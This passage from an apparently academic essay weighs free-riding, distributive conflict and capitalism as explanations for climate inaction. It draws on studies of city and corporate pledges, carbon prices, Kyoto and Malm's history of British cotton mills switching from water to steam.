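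The example supports the claim that early action can change what others want to do, but free-riding remains a problem. Texas and China benefited from research that others had paid for, and each government still has a reason to let someone else pay for the next technology, such as steel made without coal. Cheap wind power also doesn't by itself close existing coal plants. Hale accepts that a corrupt government with large oil reserves may value a stable climate so little that no realistic agreement would make cutting emissions worthwhile for it.

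He sees the Paris Agreement as built on this logic. Its pledges let willing countries start, and its five-year cycle gives the others a chance to promise more once cuts have become cheaper. A theorist who thinks free-riding is the main obstacle would mostly notice that the agreement lacks penalties.

### How far the atmosphere resembles a village commons

The atmosphere fits Ostrom's principles poorly. Törbel could keep outsiders' cows off its pastures, but no one can stop a country from using the atmosphere. It has about eight billion users, and many of the people whom warming will hurt most have little say in the negotiations. The COP's consensus rule is another weakness, since Ostrom had noticed that Swiss villages that required unanimity adapted more slowly than the rest. Her principles also call for graduated sanctions, and the Paris Agreement has no penalties.

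Monitoring is indirect as well. Governments calculate most national emissions from records of fuel sold or burned, and have to estimate what escapes from gas pipes or cleared forests. Ostrom cited a review of 93 randomly chosen projects under Kyoto's scheme for paying for emissions cuts in poorer countries. Most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each.

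Ostrom admitted that small commons are much easier to govern than the global one. Her defenders can add that she proposed many smaller groups nested inside larger ones, as in her eighth principle, rather than governing the atmosphere like a single village commons such as Törbel's. Each smaller group would have some of the features that make cooperation likely.

But nesting worked in her cases partly because the larger body had a resource to divide among its members. In a federation of nine Philippine irrigation associations, the three that supplied 48 percent of the labour and materials received 55 percent of the water. A league of cities has no such reward to offer, because a city that cuts its emissions twice as deeply as its neighbour gets no more of the stable climate. The league can offer cheaper technology, advice and prestige. These may be enough to start the chain in Hale's model,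 but they give a city no reason to make a cut that remains expensive.

### What cities, regions and companies have delivered

Estimates of what the pledges could achieve are fairly modest. Kuramochi, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond national climate action*, added up the commitments of 79 regions, about 6,000 cities and nearly 1,600 companies in ten large economies, and removed the overlaps. If all kept their promises, and nobody else did less as a result, emissions in those economies would be 3.8 to 5.5 percent lower in 2030 than under existing national policies. That cut of 1.2 to 2 billion tonnes a year would be useful, but far too small to replace national action.

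In *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation*, Hsu, Tan and colleagues (2020) examined 1,066 cities that had joined a European scheme and reported their emissions. About 60 percent were on track to meet the 2020 targets they had pledged. Since the cities had volunteered, and emissions were falling across Europe anyway, we cannot infer from this figure how much the pledges themselves achieved.

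The record of companies looks similar. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 9 percent missed their targets and another 31 percent let them disappear without reporting the result. Companies got better press and higher environmental scores when they announced their targets, but the study found no significant reaction from investors or the media when they failed. Ostrom's villagers would have recognised the problem, since a rule without a penalty rewards people more for promising to comply than for complying.

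A company may meet its emissions target without cutting emissions much. Many companies buy certificates that let them count their electricity as renewable, but these purchases probably lead to little new renewable power. In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) left the certificates out and found that the companies' combined cuts in electricity emissions no longer matched the 1.5°C goal.

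### Leakage, the already willing and power

Local cuts can also push emissions elsewhere, which economists call leakage. A European chemical firm that faces a carbon price may lose business to a competitor abroad that does not. Ostrom listed leakage among the main problems of acting below the global level. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found evidence of it in a carbon market among states in the north-eastern United States. Coal plants in those states generated less electricity, and gas plants in neighbouring states generated more. Because gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, the shift cancelled only part of the benefit. Leakage is therefore a reason to discount local cuts, and sometimes to tax imports, but it seldom makes the cuts worthless.

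Pledges also attract those who already wanted to act. Hale himself makes this criticism of polycentric theory, which he says offers few ways to compel the unwilling. He replies that the willing can make action cheap enough for others to follow. Clubs of willing states, such as the Santa Marta coalition, which wants to move away from fossil fuels, rest on the same hope. That hope is most plausible where the clean product ends up cheaper than the dirty one, as with wind power, and much less plausible for an oil exporter, which loses income when other countries stop buying.

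Ostrom's paper mostly leaves out interests like the exporter's. She traces inaction to mistrust, poor information and badly designed policies, which better institutions could in principle fix. But a gas company may lobby against a city's climate law even if it trusts everyone and understands the science. Hale does discuss such interests, arguing that they are weaker in many large cities than in national politics and that new industries such as solar power create their own lobbies.

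Cities, however, have only the powers that higher governments leave them. After Berkeley, California, banned gas connections in new buildings in 2019, more than twenty US states passed laws to stop their cities from doing the same. Ostrom's seventh principle requires outside governments to respect local rules, but it gives cities no way to enforce this.

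## Distributive conflict: the evidence against free-riding as the main obstacle

Free-riding poorly explains why US states stopped their cities from banning gas in new buildings, because a free-rider has no reason to block other people's emissions cuts. A fight over who loses money explains it better. A growing number of political scientists think such fights account for more of the world's climate inaction than free-riding does.

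### Losers who organise

According to the distributive diagnosis, climate inaction results from domestic conflict between winners and losers. On this view, climate policy imposes large losses on a few groups, such as coal owners, miners and oil-producing regions, and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else. Governments give way to the losers because they already have companies, unions and trade associations to lobby for them, while the winners barely notice what they would gain.

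Suppose a carbon tax would cost 10,000 people in the coal industry 50,000 dollars each and give 50 million other citizens cleaner air worth 20 dollars each. The country would gain 500 million dollars overall. But a miner would have a strong reason to campaign against the tax, and hardly anyone would campaign for it to gain 20 dollars.

This example involves no other country, so a treaty would not save the tax. Compensating the miners might save it, as might new industries that profit from the tax and lobby for it.

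The distributive diagnosis also differs from the anti-capitalist one, because it places the blame on particular owners, workers and regions, and implies that capitalists will be on both sides of the conflict. A wind turbine manufacturer gains from a carbon tax, while a miners' union or a state-owned coal company may lose.

### Coal mines and beach houses

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) develop this diagnosis into a theory of how the conflict changes over time. They sort economic interests by the assets people own or live from. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, speed up warming, and climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal houses and fisheries, lose value as the planet warms. People with each type of asset protect it at the expense of the other type, and wealth gives them political influence.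 A law that makes coal mines less valuable today therefore leaves their owners with less power to fight the next law. If the owners block the first law, they keep that power while coastal property loses value.

In their terms, politics becomes "existential" when a group could entirely lose something central to its life. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, the coal mine and power plants employ 8,000 people directly, and the rest of the 60,000 residents depend on them indirectly. The town venerates St Barbara, the patron saint of miners. Groups can also change sides as their assets change. For example, some carmakers that hope to profit from electric vehicles now support policies they used to resist.

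The theory also covers states that oppose emissions cuts in other countries. Colgan, Green and Hale point to Saudi Arabia, which has tried to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C limit because cuts abroad would make its oil less valuable.

The political scientist Matthew Paterson doubts that owners of vulnerable assets will matter much in climate politics. He finds the low-lying Netherlands lukewarm on climate policy, and notes that emissions per person in the Maldives roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2016 as the islands promoted tourism. Owners of beach houses feel threatened enough to act only when it is too late to save the houses. Paterson expects the real opposition to fossil fuel companies to come from owners of new low-carbon assets, such as wind farms, who have growing incomes to protect. He makes this distributive conflict part of a theory of capitalism as a system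 that needs new sources of growth when old ones close.

Jessica Green, one of the three authors, also gives green assets a large role in a later book, *Existential Politics*. She considers the owners of these assets too few and too weak, and wants to use international tax, finance and trade institutions to create more of them. She criticises net-zero targets, carbon prices and offsets for catering to the owners of fossil assets.

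### After the United States left Kyoto

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) asked how much evidence of free-riding there is in the history of climate policy. In the strong version of the collective-action account, governments match what others do and hold back unless a treaty restrains free-riding. In weaker versions, concern about free-riding is one of several influences on policy. The distributive account predicts that policy depends on the balance of power between its winners and losers at home, whatever happens abroad.

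In 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States, then the largest emitter, would stay out of the Kyoto Protocol. If the strong version of the free-riding theory were right, other governments should have held back too. Aklin and Mildenberger compared climate policy adoption before and after Bush's decision and found that governments kept adopting policies. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto in 2002, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Governments also adopted policies whether or not a treaty to contain free-riding was in place.

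Aklin and Mildenberger then reinterpret several decisions that look like responses to free-riding. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition sounds like a fear of free-riding, but Aklin and Mildenberger attribute it to domestic opponents of climate policy. Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, and the coal industry and the miners' union both opposed the treaty. That autumn, an industry coalition ran advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Some senators who wanted a treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, so we can't tell from the unanimous vote how many senators were worried about China and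 how many were protecting coal.

Bush's reversal is easier to interpret. As a candidate in 2000, he promised mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. In March 2001 he dropped the promise in a letter to four senators, in which he also complained that Kyoto exempted 80 percent of the world. But Kyoto already exempted the same countries when he made the promise, and limits on American power stations did not depend on the treaty. Between the promise and the letter, coal and electricity companies had lobbied his new administration against the limits.

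In Canada and Australia, climate policy changed when the government did. Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002, after the United States, its main trading partner, had rejected it, and announced its withdrawal in 2011 under a Conservative government with its base in oil-producing Alberta. Australia refused to ratify under one prime minister, ratified under the next in 2007, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014. The United States remained outside Kyoto throughout, so its absence cannot explain these changes.

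### Conditional and unconditional cooperators

A *conditional cooperator* contributes if others do and stops if they stop, while an *unconditional cooperator* contributes regardless. The people Ostrom studied were mostly conditional cooperators, and according to the strong version of the collective-action account, governments are too.

The political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed public opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for restraining fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were much keener on economic sanctions against polluters, which suggests that they minded free-riding but did not want to respond by polluting more.

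*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries. A government's promise to cut emissions only if others did so did not raise support abroad for ambitious policy, but an unconditional promise did. Governments that wanted money and technology from abroad gained foreign support for these transfers only if they also made an ambitious unconditional pledge. In most countries, people favoured making part of their own country's pledge conditional only if its unconditional part already matched the average effort needed to prevent dangerous warming.

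These results are evidence against using conditional offers to win over foreign voters. But an unconditional pledge abroad did make people want their own government to do more, so the results don't show that voters ignore other countries. The experiments measured only public opinion, and a finance ministry may calculate differently.

### What the free-rider model predicts

In *Comment*, a response in the same journal, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) argue that the 2020 article tested the wrong predictions, because standard models of collective action do not imply that governments match one another's policies or that they do nothing without a treaty. On this view, evidence that governments act alone does not show whether the models are right.

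The ten identical countries from earlier show why, once each can choose how much to cut. Suppose that each unit of cuts, wherever it happens, gives every country a benefit of 1, and that cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. Cutting slightly more then costs it *a* per unit. A country that considers only its own benefit stops at *a* = 1, where that cost equals the benefit. But each unit gives the ten countries a total benefit of 10, so together they would do best if each cut 10 units.

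| Cuts by each country | Total cuts | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Without a treaty, each of the ten countries cuts emissions by 1 unit. If one stops, the other nine still do best by cutting 1 unit each, because the benefit of their own cuts hasn't changed. A researcher who looked for inaction or retaliation would find neither, even though free-riding left each country 40.5 worse off. Counting climate laws doesn't help, because the count could be the same whether each country cuts 1 unit or 10.

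The criticism weakens the comparison of policies before and after 2001 more than it weakens the case studies. Free-riding explains why a country stops at 1 when the best joint level is 10, but not why a government does less than 1 or moves between 0 and 1 as parties win and lose elections. Conflict at home can explain both, but a country that overcame only that conflict would still stop at 1.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence for free-riding was still missing. Their complaint is reasonable, because a model that fits both action and inaction gains no support from either. The same standard applies to the distributive account, and Aklin and Mildenberger had acknowledged in 2020 that much of the record fits both explanations.

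### Do larger countries charge more for carbon?

*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) looks for a pattern that only free-riding predicts. If two of the ten countries merged, the new country would count the benefit to both halves and cut 2 units in each half instead of 1. So if countries differ only in population, one with twice as many people should set a carbon price twice as high. Treaties strengthen this effect, because in the paper's version of Barrett's model at most two countries sign, usually the two largest, and they then raise their prices further.

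In 2020, the carbon price averaged over all emissions was about $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden. If free-riding were the main obstacle, the United States should have the highest price of the three, because it has about 33 times as many people as Sweden and 2.6 times as many as Japan.

Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon price across 195 countries. The result held when they excluded China and India and when they looked only at Europe. Among countries with a carbon price, they still found no relationship after controlling for income, reliance on fossil fuels, quality of government, air pollution and expected climate damage.

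The estimate seems precise enough that noisy data alone would not explain this result. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does 100 dollars of damage worldwide. Each additional percentage point of world population should then add about 1 dollar to a country's price. The full-sample estimate was minus 0.22 dollars, and a rough margin of error reaches only to about plus 0.4 dollars.

The American price of 73 cents is also lower than national self-interest would justify. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and a quarter of its output. With the same 100 dollars of damage, a government that cared only about Americans would charge between 4 and 25 dollars, depending on whether it used the country's share of people or of output. Free-riding cannot explain a price as low as 73 cents, but lobbying by the coal industry might.

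Carbon prices are a poor measure of climate policy, which weakens the test. The United States relies more on subsidies and regulation, which the data omit. Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that lowered income taxes, so the government had a fiscal reason for the tax as well as a climate one. If small countries prefer carbon taxes and large ones prefer regulation, the size effect could exist without showing up in prices.

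The paper also draws on two surveys. In one, experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC named opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle, and rated free-riding as very important less often than most other obstacles. In the other, specialists in carbon pricing recommended a higher carbon price for their own country if it acted alone, with a tax on carbon-heavy imports, than for the whole world acting together. A higher price when acting alone makes no sense for a free-rider, but it can make sense for a government that cares about people everywhere. If other countries cut too little, and each extra tonne of emissions does more damage than the last, then each tonne that government avoids prevents more harm than it would if every country did its share.

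### Learning from other countries

In many free-rider models, a country does less when others do more, because the first emissions cuts prevent the worst damage and later ones are worth less. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested this using climate laws from 1990 to 2024 in 199 countries and the European Union. A country tended to pass more laws in the year after others had passed more, and two indexes of how strict policies are showed the same pattern.

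Melnick also looked at American presidential elections, which change what other governments expect from the United States. After Joe Biden won in 2020, the probability that a country passed a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, against an average of about 12 percent. After Donald Trump won in 2016, it fell by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. If free-riding were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite in both cases. The 2020 estimate draws on roughly four years either side of the election, including the pandemic and a new round of Paris pledges, which could also have affected lawmaking. Melnick reports that the result survives adjustments for such events.

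His explanation is that climate policies reveal information. In his model, two countries are unsure how much a green economy will pay off, and each has some private evidence. If the first country invests heavily, the second infers that the first had favorable evidence. The second then has less need to act, because the first has already done some of the work, but more reason to think that acting will pay off.

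Suppose the second country's benefit is the square root of total cuts, multiplied by a value it can only estimate, and each unit it cuts costs it 0.25. If it estimates the value at 1, it wants total cuts of 4, so when the first country cuts 1 unit, the second cuts 3. If the first country cuts 2 units and the second learns nothing from this, the second cuts only 2, which is free-riding. But if the first country's extra effort persuades the second that the value is 1.25, the second wants total cuts of 6.25 and cuts 4.25 itself. It would cut more than its original 3 units if its estimate rose by more than about 12 percent.

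This resembles Hale's catalytic chain, with information in place of falling costs. It also fits evidence in *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) that carbon pricing spreads from one country to others. But governments may also act at the same time because solar panels have become cheaper everywhere or a summit deadline is near. Melnick describes the link between countries' laws as a correlation rather than proof of cause.

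His results also fit poorly with a purely domestic account. If governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, an American election should not have changed how many laws other countries passed. His model still includes free-riding, so a positive correlation shows at most that something else outweighs it.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Some findings that seem to support the distributive explanation fit free-riding just as well. Schmidt and colleagues cite a study of more than 200 national and regional jurisdictions in which heavy use of fossil fuels was a key barrier to carbon pricing. Heavy users have more powerful fossil fuel companies, but they would also pay more to cut emissions, and a free-rider model predicts that countries facing higher costs will do less.

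A better test would change one cause while holding the other fixed. Cheap shale gas, which had little to do with climate treaties, closed many American coal mines. If politicians from the districts that lost mines became more willing to vote for climate laws while other countries' policies stayed the same, that would support the distributive account. If they became more willing only after China or India made a binding commitment, free-riding would look more important.

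A partial test came in November 2014, when China and the United States made a joint announcement in which China promised that its emissions would peak by around 2030. Americans who had opposed climate policy on the grounds that China was doing nothing now had a reason to reconsider, but Republican leaders in the Senate attacked the deal. They could reply that the promise was weak and distant, so a binding commitment would be a fairer test. Private records from ministries and companies would also help, since a coal company has good reason to cite China in public whatever its actual reasons for opposing climate policy.

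Governments would judge particular policies differently depending on whether the main obstacle is free-riding or distributive conflict. Nordhaus dismissed a border charge on the carbon in imports as too weak to make other countries join a climate club. But if the main obstacle is domestic steelmakers' fear of losing customers to foreign rivals, the same charge may be enough, because it only has to protect those steelmakers from cheaper, dirtier imports.

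## The argument that capitalism drives fossil fuel use

The distributive diagnosis explains how coal and oil companies block climate laws, but not why such companies exist or why whole economies run on what they sell. The anti-capitalist diagnosis starts with why owners of capital turned to fossil fuels. The Swedish human ecologist Andreas Malm has given the most detailed answer. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (2013), he examined why British cotton mills gave up water power for steam, and he extended the argument in his book *Fossil Capital* (2016).

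### Why the cotton mills left their rivers

Before steam engines, people in Britain burned coal mainly to heat homes and to process things like salt, glass and iron. A household needs only so much heat, so this kind of demand grew slowly. Once steam engines could turn a wheel, coal could power almost any kind of manufacturing, and its use could grow as fast as industry did. Cotton was the first big industry to switch to steam power, which is why Malm looks for the origin of global warming there. In 1850, Britain alone produced more than 60 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

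British cotton mills were slow to switch from water to steam. James Watt patented an engine that could drive machinery in 1784, but in 1800 the mills had only 84 engines from his firm and about a thousand water wheels. Steam overtook water some time between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s.

Historians used to explain the switch from water to steam by a shortage of water power. Malm disputes this, citing a 1983 survey in which Robert Gordon calculated how much power the rivers of the English textile districts could have supplied in 1838. Mills were using 3.4 percent of it on the Irwell, which runs through Manchester, and 7.2 percent on the Spodden, the most crowded river in the survey. Steam also cost more, because mills had to buy coal. One historian estimated that a unit of horsepower in a cotton mill in 1840 cost £86 with steam and £59 with water. Engines weren't clearly more powerful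 either. In 1838 the average engine in an English cotton mill was more powerful than the average water wheel, but Malm points out in *Fossil Capital* that the reverse was true in Scotland and that the largest mills of the period ran on water.

His own explanation is that steam gave owners more power over their workers. A water mill had to stand beside a good stretch of river, often in a thinly populated valley where few people wanted factory work. The owner had to build a village, bring in workers from the towns and persuade them to stay. If they went on strike, he couldn't easily replace them. The Ashworth brothers, who ran water mills near Bolton, sacked the leaders of a strike in 1830 and then struggled to find other spinners. A steam mill could stand in Manchester, among what the economist John McCulloch called "a population trained to industrious habits".

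Events in Greenock, near Glasgow, came close to an experiment on whether manufacturers would choose cheaper water power over steam. The engineer Robert Thom built reservoirs and channels there that could supply 33 mills. When the water began to flow in 1827, only four sites had tenants, none of whom made cotton. A financial panic had just ruined many investors, which might explain the slow start. But seven years later about thirty sites were still empty, while manufacturers had put up many steam mills in Glasgow, where power cost nearly seven times as much. Thom thought they preferred Glasgow for its trade and its trained workers.

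Steam also gave owners more control over working hours. Rivers run low in a drought and can stop a water wheel when they flood. Owners used to send workers home when this happened, then make them work up to two extra hours a day once the river recovered. The Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and teenagers, and allowed water mills only half an hour of extra time a day. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 was stricter. Owners of steam mills could respond by running the engine faster. One Lancashire manager told a factory inspector in 1848 that his weavers now made as much cloth in ten hours as they had in twelve.

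### What economic historians dispute

The weakest part of this case is the claim that water was plentiful around Manchester. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”*, recalculated the power of Britain's rivers from detailed height maps, climate records and a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites. Their estimates of the available power were less than half of Gordon's. For most of Britain, these estimates still support Malm, since no county was using more than 14 percent of its water power in 1838. But the textile mills on the Irwell were using about 40 percent, and on some of its tributaries the figure ranged from 41 to 153 percent (above 100 percent, the wheels had more capacity than the river could drive). Many owners bought their first engine to pump water back up to the wheel.

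This matters because Manchester was the centre of the industry, but it doesn't explain Glasgow. Mills on the River Cart, west of the city, used at most 11 percent of the river's power. Jonell and colleagues accept that something else must explain the change in places like this. They also think Manchester's mill owners could not realistically have moved to rivers with fewer mills, since they needed the town's workers, craftsmen and markets. So water was scarce in Manchester partly because owners had reasons to stay there, including labour.

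Another objection is that mill owners may simply have chosen coal because it was cheaper overall. An anonymous spinner calculated in 1826 that water power saved a mill £1 10s per horsepower, but that building a village and collecting workers cost more than the saving. Malm answers that this cost itself needs explaining, because workers were expensive to collect only in an economy where owners depended on hired labour. An economist might reply that this doesn't change the owner's sums. Both sides can agree about what happened in the mills and still draw different lessons. If owners were weighing up costs, a high enough tax on coal might have kept them using water power.

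Malm's evidence also gives more support to the claim that mill owners adopted steam for access to workers than to the claim that they adopted it for power over them. A mill that needed skilled spinners had good reason to move to town even if nobody went on strike. The strikes and the Factory Acts are better evidence for the claim about power, and they came at about the right time to explain the switch, but steam mills had been spreading in Manchester since 1790.

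### Klein, Moore, Foster and Huber

Other writers who blame capitalism disagree with Malm about when the damage began. The environmental historian Jason Moore dates it to around 1450. He calls the period since then the Capitalocene, the age of capital, as an alternative to the Anthropocene, the age of humans. In his account, capitalism depends on cheap labour, food, energy and raw materials, and moves elsewhere when it has used them up. On Madeira, for example, sugar planters burned the island's forests to boil cane, and production collapsed in the early sixteenth century as the wood ran out. Moore's account explains deforestation well but carbon dioxide less well, because fossil fuel emissions were tiny for most of the period.

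In *This Changes Everything* (2014), the journalist Naomi Klein argues that governments began to take climate change seriously in the late 1980s, just as they were privatising industries, cutting regulation and signing trade agreements. She writes that the necessary policies "fundamentally conflict with deregulated capitalism". In one of her examples, the Canadian province of Ontario favoured locally made solar equipment until the World Trade Organization ruled against it. Klein is mainly explaining why governments failed to act once they knew about the danger, and the dates fit that explanation. Deregulation can't be what made economies depend on fossil fuels, because emissions had already nearly tripled between 1950 and 1973, when governments regulated business much more heavily.

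The sociologist John Bellamy Foster develops Karl Marx's idea that capitalism breaks the cycles of exchange between people and nature. He calls this break the metabolic rift. In Marx's example, farms sent food to the cities, the nutrients in it ended up in the Thames as sewage, and the soil grew poorer. Foster and his colleagues apply the idea to carbon, which industry releases faster than plants and oceans can absorb. Moore objects that the idea of a rift implies that society and nature are separate.

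In *Climate Change as Class War* (2022), the geographer Matthew Huber is most concerned with who decides how goods are made. He studied a nitrogen fertiliser plant in Louisiana that consumes huge amounts of natural gas. People who eat food grown with the fertiliser have no say in how the plant runs and have probably never heard of it. Huber therefore thinks campaigns about personal carbon footprints target the wrong people. He wants climate activists to organise with workers, starting with unions in the electricity industry, and to win public ownership of that industry.

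### Four claims that people run together

When people say that capitalism causes climate change, they may mean any of four things:

1. Capital must accumulate.
2. Competition compels each firm.
3. Private owners control energy investment.
4. Nobody can reform the system in time.

Malm argues for the first with a formula from Marx. An owner spends money (M) on commodities (C), namely labour and means of production. Production (P) turns these into new commodities (C′), which he sells for more money than he started with (M′):

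M – C … P … C′ – M′

A capitalist invests money only if he expects to get more back. He then reinvests the extra money in a larger round of production, and so on without end. Malm counts fossil fuels among the means of production, so every round releases carbon dioxide. Suppose a mill owner spends £10,000, makes a 10 percent profit each round and reinvests all of it. After ten rounds he is spending almost £26,000, and if he still burns the same amount of coal per pound spent, he burns 2.6 times as much coal as he did at the start.

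The obvious objection is that the formula requires the money to grow but does not show that coal use must grow with it, which is a factual question. Suppose his capital still grows by 10 percent every round, but the coal he burns for each pound falls by 10 percent. After ten rounds he burns about a tenth less coal than at the start. Britain's own emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by around four-fifths, although some of what Britons buy now causes emissions abroad. Stopping warming takes much more than a slow decline in emissions, and advocates of degrowth and their critics disagree about whether growth can continue at all while emissions fall to zero. The socialist states are another test of the argument, since they burned a great deal of coal without private capitalists.

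The first claim also depends on the second, because the mill owner could spend his profit on a country house instead of reinvesting it. Marx answers that competitors who reinvested would soon undersell him. The same pressure makes it hard for one steelmaker to pay for clean production while its rivals use coal. But competition compels firms to cut costs, which leads them to coal only while coal is cheaper. Where clean power costs less, a company that keeps using coal risks being undersold.

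The third claim has the most direct evidence. Mill owners, not their workers, chose between water and steam. Today companies and banks decide which power plants to build, and customers choose from what gets built. However, governments own many of the world's largest oil companies, and they too have been slow to leave oil in the ground. Another problem for Huber's plan is that workers in fossil fuel industries may side with their employers, as the distributive diagnosis predicts and as the American miners' union did over Kyoto.

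The fourth and most far-reaching claim is that cutting emissions will require "a radical overthrow of the current economic order", as the publisher's description of *Fossil Capital*, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, concludes. On this view, partial reforms leave fossil fuel owners with the money and influence to reverse them, as happened to Australia's carbon price, and if time is short, there isn't enough of it to pass the same law repeatedly. But revolution could be slow too. No large country has a majority ready to abolish private ownership, and building one could easily take longer than passing a carbon tax. Governments can also redirect industry quickly, when they want to, without abolishing private ownership. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks and aircraft, and their shareholders still owned the factories when the war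 ended.

Klein's argument doesn't depend on the fourth claim, since much of what she asks for is public investment and stricter regulation. Someone who accepts only the second and third claims could support a carbon price and a public electricity company without wanting to change the rest of the economy.

### The coercive laws of competition

On the second claim, the anti-capitalist diagnosis nearly agrees with its rival. Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* that free competition confronts owners with "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist". He didn't think it mattered much whether a particular owner was kind or cruel. His example was 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, that petitioned in 1863 for a law on child labour. They said they deplored the long hours but competition prevented them from ending them by agreement. Parliament brought the potteries under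 the Factory Acts the following year.

This is a collective-action problem, and the firms proposed mutual coercion, Hardin's solution, a century before he did. Malm describes another case in *Fleeing the Flowing Commons* (2014). Planned reservoirs would have steadied Lancashire's rivers, and water would have been cheaper than steam, but the mill owners never managed to share the building costs and coordinate their use of the river, as the schemes required. Suppose a reservoir costs £10,000 and is worth £800 to each of twenty mills downstream. Together the mills would have a net gain of £6,000, but none would build it alone, and each could free-ride if the others did.

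An economist who believes in the collective-action diagnosis could accept all of this story. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, Malm blames "anarchic competition", which is a different name for what the economist sees. The economist and the Marxist disagree about what caused the problem. To the economist, a shared river and several independent users are enough to cause it, and twenty publicly owned mills with separate budgets might have failed in the same way. Ostrom would add that Valencia's farmers have shared their canals for centuries. To a Marxist, the mills were independent because the law gave each one to a private owner, and they competed so hard because each owner had to make a profit or go out of business. The owners were also partly responsible for this system, since they led the fight in Parliament to keep its rules.

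They also disagree about whether anyone can change the rules one at a time. The Factory Acts are good evidence that people can. Workers and reformers won a limit on working hours even though most mill owners opposed it, and the limit applied to every owner, so none lost out by obeying while others cheated. Yet owners made up for the shorter day by speeding up their engines, and Malm argues that the law helped to end the use of water power. A Marxist can say that owners who keep control of production will always find another way to protect their profits. A critic could reply that Parliament was not trying to save water power and could have taxed coal if it had wanted to.

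### Cheap solar panels and low profits

Solar power is evidence against the claim that profit-seeking companies cannot replace fossil fuels. The price of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 percent in the decade to 2019, and the price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by a similar amount since 2010. The World Economic Forum's *Explained* (2020) attributes the fall to learning, as manufacturers get better at making equipment the more of it they make. The cost of solar power depends mostly on equipment because sunlight is free, while the cost of coal power depends heavily on the price of coal. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of the total ever produced, and ten doublings at that rate reduce the price to about 11 percent of its starting level. Renewables already made up 72 percent of the world's new generating capacity in 2019.

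In 2013 Malm doubted that capital could rely on sun and wind, since owners want power at any hour and in any place. Batteries now store some midday solar power for use in the evening. Malm also said that nobody could send solar power from the Sahara to the Yangzi Delta. That is still true, but China sends wind and solar power, mixed with coal power, from its western deserts to eastern provinces over lines more than 3,000 kilometres long.

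Governments deserve much of the credit for making solar power cheaper. Germany guaranteed producers high prices for it when it was still expensive, and China lent its solar manufacturers money on easy terms. This is evidence against relying on markets alone, but hardly against reforming capitalism, because both countries had large private industries.

The geographer Brett Christophers gives a better reply in *The Price Is Wrong* (2024), where he argues that people who celebrate cheap solar power should look at profits rather than prices. Interviewing Christophers in *Are markets the right tool for decarbonizing*, Roberts says it is close to conventional wisdom in energy circles that the main economic barrier has gone because wind and solar are now cheaper than fossil fuels. Christophers replies that nobody builds a solar farm because its electricity is cheap. As he explains in Jacobin's *Why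 Private Investment Isn’t Driving a Rapid Green Transition* (2024), banks ask how much profit a project will make over the next twenty or twenty-five years, and developers go ahead only if that is high enough.

Lower costs often don't make solar farms more profitable. Suppose a farm costs 1 million dollars a year, nearly all of it to repay the money used to build it, and produces 25,000 megawatt-hours. It breaks even at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour and makes a profit of 250,000 dollars at 50. Then other solar farms open nearby. They all produce most at midday, and because sunlight is free, they will sell at almost any price. If the average price they receive falls to 36 dollars, the first farm loses 100,000 dollars a year. A newer farm with costs 20 percent lower would still make money at 36 dollars, but it would lose money if it and others like it pushed the price down to 30. The whole saving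 would then go to customers. Gas plants have some protection because gas sets the price of electricity in many markets, so their income tends to rise when their fuel costs do.

In an interview in BNN Bloomberg's *Profits, Not Prices, Drive Renewable Development, New Book Says*, Christophers calls running solar and wind farms "kind of a shitty business", with returns that are low and hard to predict. A review on the website Resilience quotes him as saying that the big new oil and gas projects of the 2020s promise much higher returns. This would explain why an oil company that knows solar power is cheap still drills for oil. He told Uppsala University, in *The market will not solve the climate crisis* (2025), that wind and solar farms still depend heavily on state support, although many governments have ended their subsidies since the late 2010s.

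Christophers's argument nearly reverses Malm's. Malm's mill owners paid extra for steam because it gave them more control, whereas Christophers's investors turn down cheap energy because competition leaves them too little of the gain. Both accounts support the claim that owners make the decisions and base them on profit.

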